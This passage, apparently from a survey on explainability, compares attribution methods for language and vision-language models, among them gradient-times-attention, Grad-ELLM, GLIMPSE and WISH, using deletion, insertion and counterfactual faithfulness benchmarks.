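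Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that their average equals a target. They repeat the test for 19 targets between 0.05 and 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. With a target of 0.5, the first method's scores become 0.76, 0.56, 0.40 and 0.27, and the second's become 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47. Both now keep two words on average, but the first still favours the top word much more strongly, so the two methods can get different results even though they rank the words identically.

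When the amount of text removed was controlled, Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, though on Mistral it led the next method by only 0.520 to 0.517. On Llama it averaged 0.919, compared with 0.768 for attention, but that lead comes from BoolQ. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55 and attention 0.57. Every method scored above 1.5 on BoolQ, which is peculiar because a value above 1 means that removing part of the text changed the output more than removing all of it. Random scores got 1.89 on BoolQ, higher than attention's 1.57.

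On sufficiency, Grad-ELLM did slightly worse than attention with both models. Results were similar with a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, where the two methods were almost level on comprehensiveness, at 0.420 and 0.416, and attention did better on sufficiency. Huang and Chan also report that most methods beat random scores only when the target was above about 0.5.

### Rankings on three classification tasks

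Two other tests use only the order in which a method ranks the tokens. The deletion test removes tokens from the top of the ranking, 5% at a time, and records how often the predicted label changes, so higher is better. The insertion test puts the top-ranked tokens back first and records how often the label still differs from the original, so lower is better. The table gives averages over IMDB, SST2 and BoolQ. Value zeroing, the slowest method in the table, zeroes one token's representation at a time and measures the effect.

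| Ranking | Llama, deletion | Llama, insertion | Mistral, deletion | Mistral, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 0.276 | 0.152 | 0.302 | 0.143 |
| Positive part of product | 0.284 | 0.158 | 0.270 | 0.176 |
| Grad-ELLM, loosened weights | 0.269 | 0.175 | 0.271 | 0.174 |
| Input times gradient | 0.265 | 0.144 | 0.260 | 0.142 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.245 | 0.153 | 0.252 | 0.152 |
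| Value zeroing | 0.286 | 0.150 | 0.283 | 0.162 |
| Random | 0.231 | 0.213 | 0.238 | 0.224 |

The method in the second row is the closest one tested to the original product. It clearly beats a random order but does worse than plain attention in 9 of the 12 comparisons (two models, three tasks and two tests). Serrano and Smith found that ranking by the product usually reaches decisive items sooner than ranking by attention. That result does not hold for these models, at least with this form of the product.

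The comparison isn't entirely fair to the gradient-times-attention product. The attention ranking uses only the last layer, while the product combines several layers that Huang and Chan chose for their other measures. They also discard negative products and differentiate only the predicted label's raw score, ignoring the other label's. They did not test a signed product based on the difference between the two labels' scores.

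The best method also depends on the task. On IMDB, attention did much better than input times gradient in both tests with both models. On BoolQ, input times gradient did best or nearly best. With Llama, its insertion score on BoolQ was 0.10, compared with 0.18 for the product, 0.19 for attention and 0.21 for a random order.

The layout of the prompts may explain this. In the sentiment tasks, the instruction comes first and the review comes last, so the output position can draw on the review's words directly. In BoolQ, as in Yang and Liu's prompts, the question comes after the text, so the question's words can collect information from the text in earlier layers. A gradient with respect to the input vectors includes this indirect path, whereas the gradient-times-attention product at the output position covers only the last step.

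Gradient-times-attention still has the advantage of speed. On IMDB with Llama, Grad-ELLM took 0.32 seconds per review, about the same as attention. Input times gradient took 0.63 seconds, integrated gradients 6.5 and value zeroing 45.

### Models that write about images

Two studies test gradient-times-attention scores on vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and generate text. The model receives the image as a series of tokens, one for each patch, and the scores rank the patches.

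Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, explains whole answers instead of single words. The method takes the positive part of the product in every head and combines the results in three stages:

- Within a layer, heads count for more if their attention falls where the gradients are positive.
- Across layers, the weight depends on the size of the gradients and on a factor that grows with depth.
- Across the answer, tokens count for more if the model was confident in them and if they are closely linked to the prompt.

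The closest baseline is Chefer and colleagues' 2021 method, which also uses the positive part of the gradient-attention product but weights all heads and layers equally. Shen tested both methods on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, using questions about images for which people had marked where they looked. The deletion column below shows how much of the model's confidence remains while the top 30% of patches are removed, so lower is better. In the insertion column, higher is better.

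| Method | Rank correlation with people | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 0.015 | 0.723 | 0.249 |
| Positive product, all layers | −0.153 | 0.896 | 0.194 |
| Positive product, last 12 layers | 0.171 | 0.719 | 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.250 | 0.617 | 0.424 |

When applied equally to all layers, gradient-times-attention did worse than plain attention on every measure. Restricting it to the last 12 layers made it better than attention, though only slightly on deletion. GLIMPSE uses all layers, but without its depth factor, its correlation with the human data fell to −0.167, about as bad as the baseline's. The other two stages mattered much less. Shen reports the settings that gave the best results, so GLIMPSE's lead is probably somewhat overstated.

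*WISH*, from November 2026, uses attention-gradient products to choose heads, then drops the attention weights when it draws the map. It first estimates how much a word's score would fall if a head could no longer attend to a set of image patches R:

Σⱼ aⱼ(gⱼ − ḡ) / (1 − Σⱼ aⱼ)

Both sums run over the patches in R. The formula extends the estimate for rescaled erasure from one token to a group. The method puts only patches with positive terms in R, ranks all heads by the resulting estimate, and keeps those before the point where the ranked values level off, typically 60 to 100 heads out of more than 1,000. The final map combines the positive gradients in those heads, with some smoothing.

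The paper also tests the positive part of the plain product, summed over all heads and layers. Two of its tasks resemble classification, because the target is the name of an ImageNet class or a short answer to a question from VQAv2. The table averages the paper's figures over six models. This time higher is better for deletion, because it measures the drop in the target's probability, and lower is better for insertion.

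| Method | ImageNet, deletion | ImageNet, insertion | VQAv2, deletion | VQAv2, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.93 | 1.32 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Positive part of product | 0.99 | 1.27 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| WISH | 1.30 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

The plain product beat attention in 20 of the 24 comparisons, usually by a small margin, and tied in three. WISH beat the product in 20 of the 24, sometimes by a large margin. On another dataset, using all heads with positive scores instead of the selected ones lowered WISH's deletion result from 2.21 to 1.76, which suggests that much of its advantage comes from leaving out most of the heads.

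The paper compared its estimates with exact measurements made by blocking one head at a time. The median rank correlation was at least 0.999 for every model. Both quantities are based on the word's score as read from the vector just after that head's own layer, as if the model ended there. Little of the network lies between the head and that score, so there is little to make a first-order estimate inaccurate. The comparison also covers only heads, so it doesn't show whether the patches within a head are in the right order.

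For a single word, the exact measurement took only 1.4 to 1.5 times as long as the estimate, but in large batches it took more than ten times as long. Someone explaining a single decision may therefore not need a proxy.

GLIMPSE's weighting of output tokens has no effect on a one-word text label, because there is only one token to weight. WISH's smoothing relies on neighbouring image patches belonging to the same object, so it doesn't suit text, where neighbouring words can have opposite effects. The choice of heads and layers still matters, but late layers may be a worse choice for text. Wang and colleagues found that information collects at label words in the early layers, and Huang and Chan found that the best number of layers varied with the dataset and the measure.

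### Learned and second-order alternatives

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) address the same weaknesses by learning how much each head's attention weights should count. They remove parts of some inputs, measure the effects, and fit a coefficient for each head to those measurements. They report that this does about as well as methods that need many removals for every explanation, with far less computation. Gradients also distinguish between heads and need no training, but training on real removals can correct for heads whose gradients are regularly misleading.

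Pramanik and Bastian (2026) argue in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* that linear approximations miss too much of how decoder-only models generate text. Their score combines a measure of how tokens influence one another across layers, a second-order curvature term, and the change in the model's output when a token is masked. They report that it is more faithful than existing methods on several models, though the masking requires extra runs of the model.

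Such comparisons often omit gradient times attention. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates its methods on six language models against three others: input times gradient, a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values, and ReAGent, which replaces tokens with plausible alternatives. None of the three multiplies attention by its gradient. Huang and Chan's result for the version with ordinary attention weights therefore remains the most relevant one for text labels, although it was a side experiment in a paper on another topic.

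### Fluent replacements

In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024), Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh avoid unnatural inputs by replacing words with others that fit. They mask the 10% of tokens that a method ranks highest, and a second language model fills the gaps with fluent text meant to produce the second most likely label. If the predicted label doesn't change, they mask another 10%, up to half of the text. The less masking it takes to change the label, the more faithful they consider the method.

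The tests compared a version of Gemma-2b fine-tuned on each task with the ordinary instruction-tuned version. An altered sentence counted as unnatural if the classifier assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99% of the original sentences. The table shows the share of unnatural inputs on SST-2, with ranges over three rankings and, in the first row, three editors.

| Treatment of top-ranked tokens | Fine-tuned | Instruction-tuned |
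|---|---|---|
| Fluent replacement | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |
| Erasing the tokens | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Zeroing attention to them | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Mask or unknown-word token | 0–1.8% | 93.3–99.8% |

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh think that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to odd wording, so the low figures for the fine-tuned model don't show that its inputs were well written. With the instruction-tuned model, which methods came out as most faithful also depended on the treatment, whereas the three editors gave largely the same results. This is a concern for Huang and Chan's results, because they used instruction-tuned models and removed tokens or set their vectors to zero.

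Even with fluent replacements, the instruction-tuned model was harder to explain than the fine-tuned one. On SST-2, with the smallest editor, ranking tokens by gradient size required masking 33.5% of the text for the fine-tuned model, compared with 44.6% for a random order. For the instruction-tuned model, the figures were 41.4% and 44.8%, and no method consistently beat a random order on news topics. These averages count every failed attempt as 50%, which makes the differences look smaller than they are.

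Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested gradients, input times gradient, integrated gradients, an approximation of Shapley values and single-token erasure. They included no score based on attention, with or without gradients. Their test measures something slightly different from erasure, because the editor adds new evidence. It can replace "superb" with "dreadful", but it can also replace "quite" with "not", even if "quite" had hardly affected the original decision.

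*ICE* (2026) compares attention with gradients on seven newer models and finds, in several languages, that the results again depend on how the tester alters the text. With LFM2 on French text, gradients scored 73.4% for faithfulness and attention 59.6%. With Qwen on German text, attention scored slightly higher, 82.7% to 80.4%. The choice of method mattered less on long texts, with differences below 2.1 points on IMDB reviews compared with 11.8 on SST-2's short sentences. The model's confidence in its answer did not predict how faithful the explanation was.
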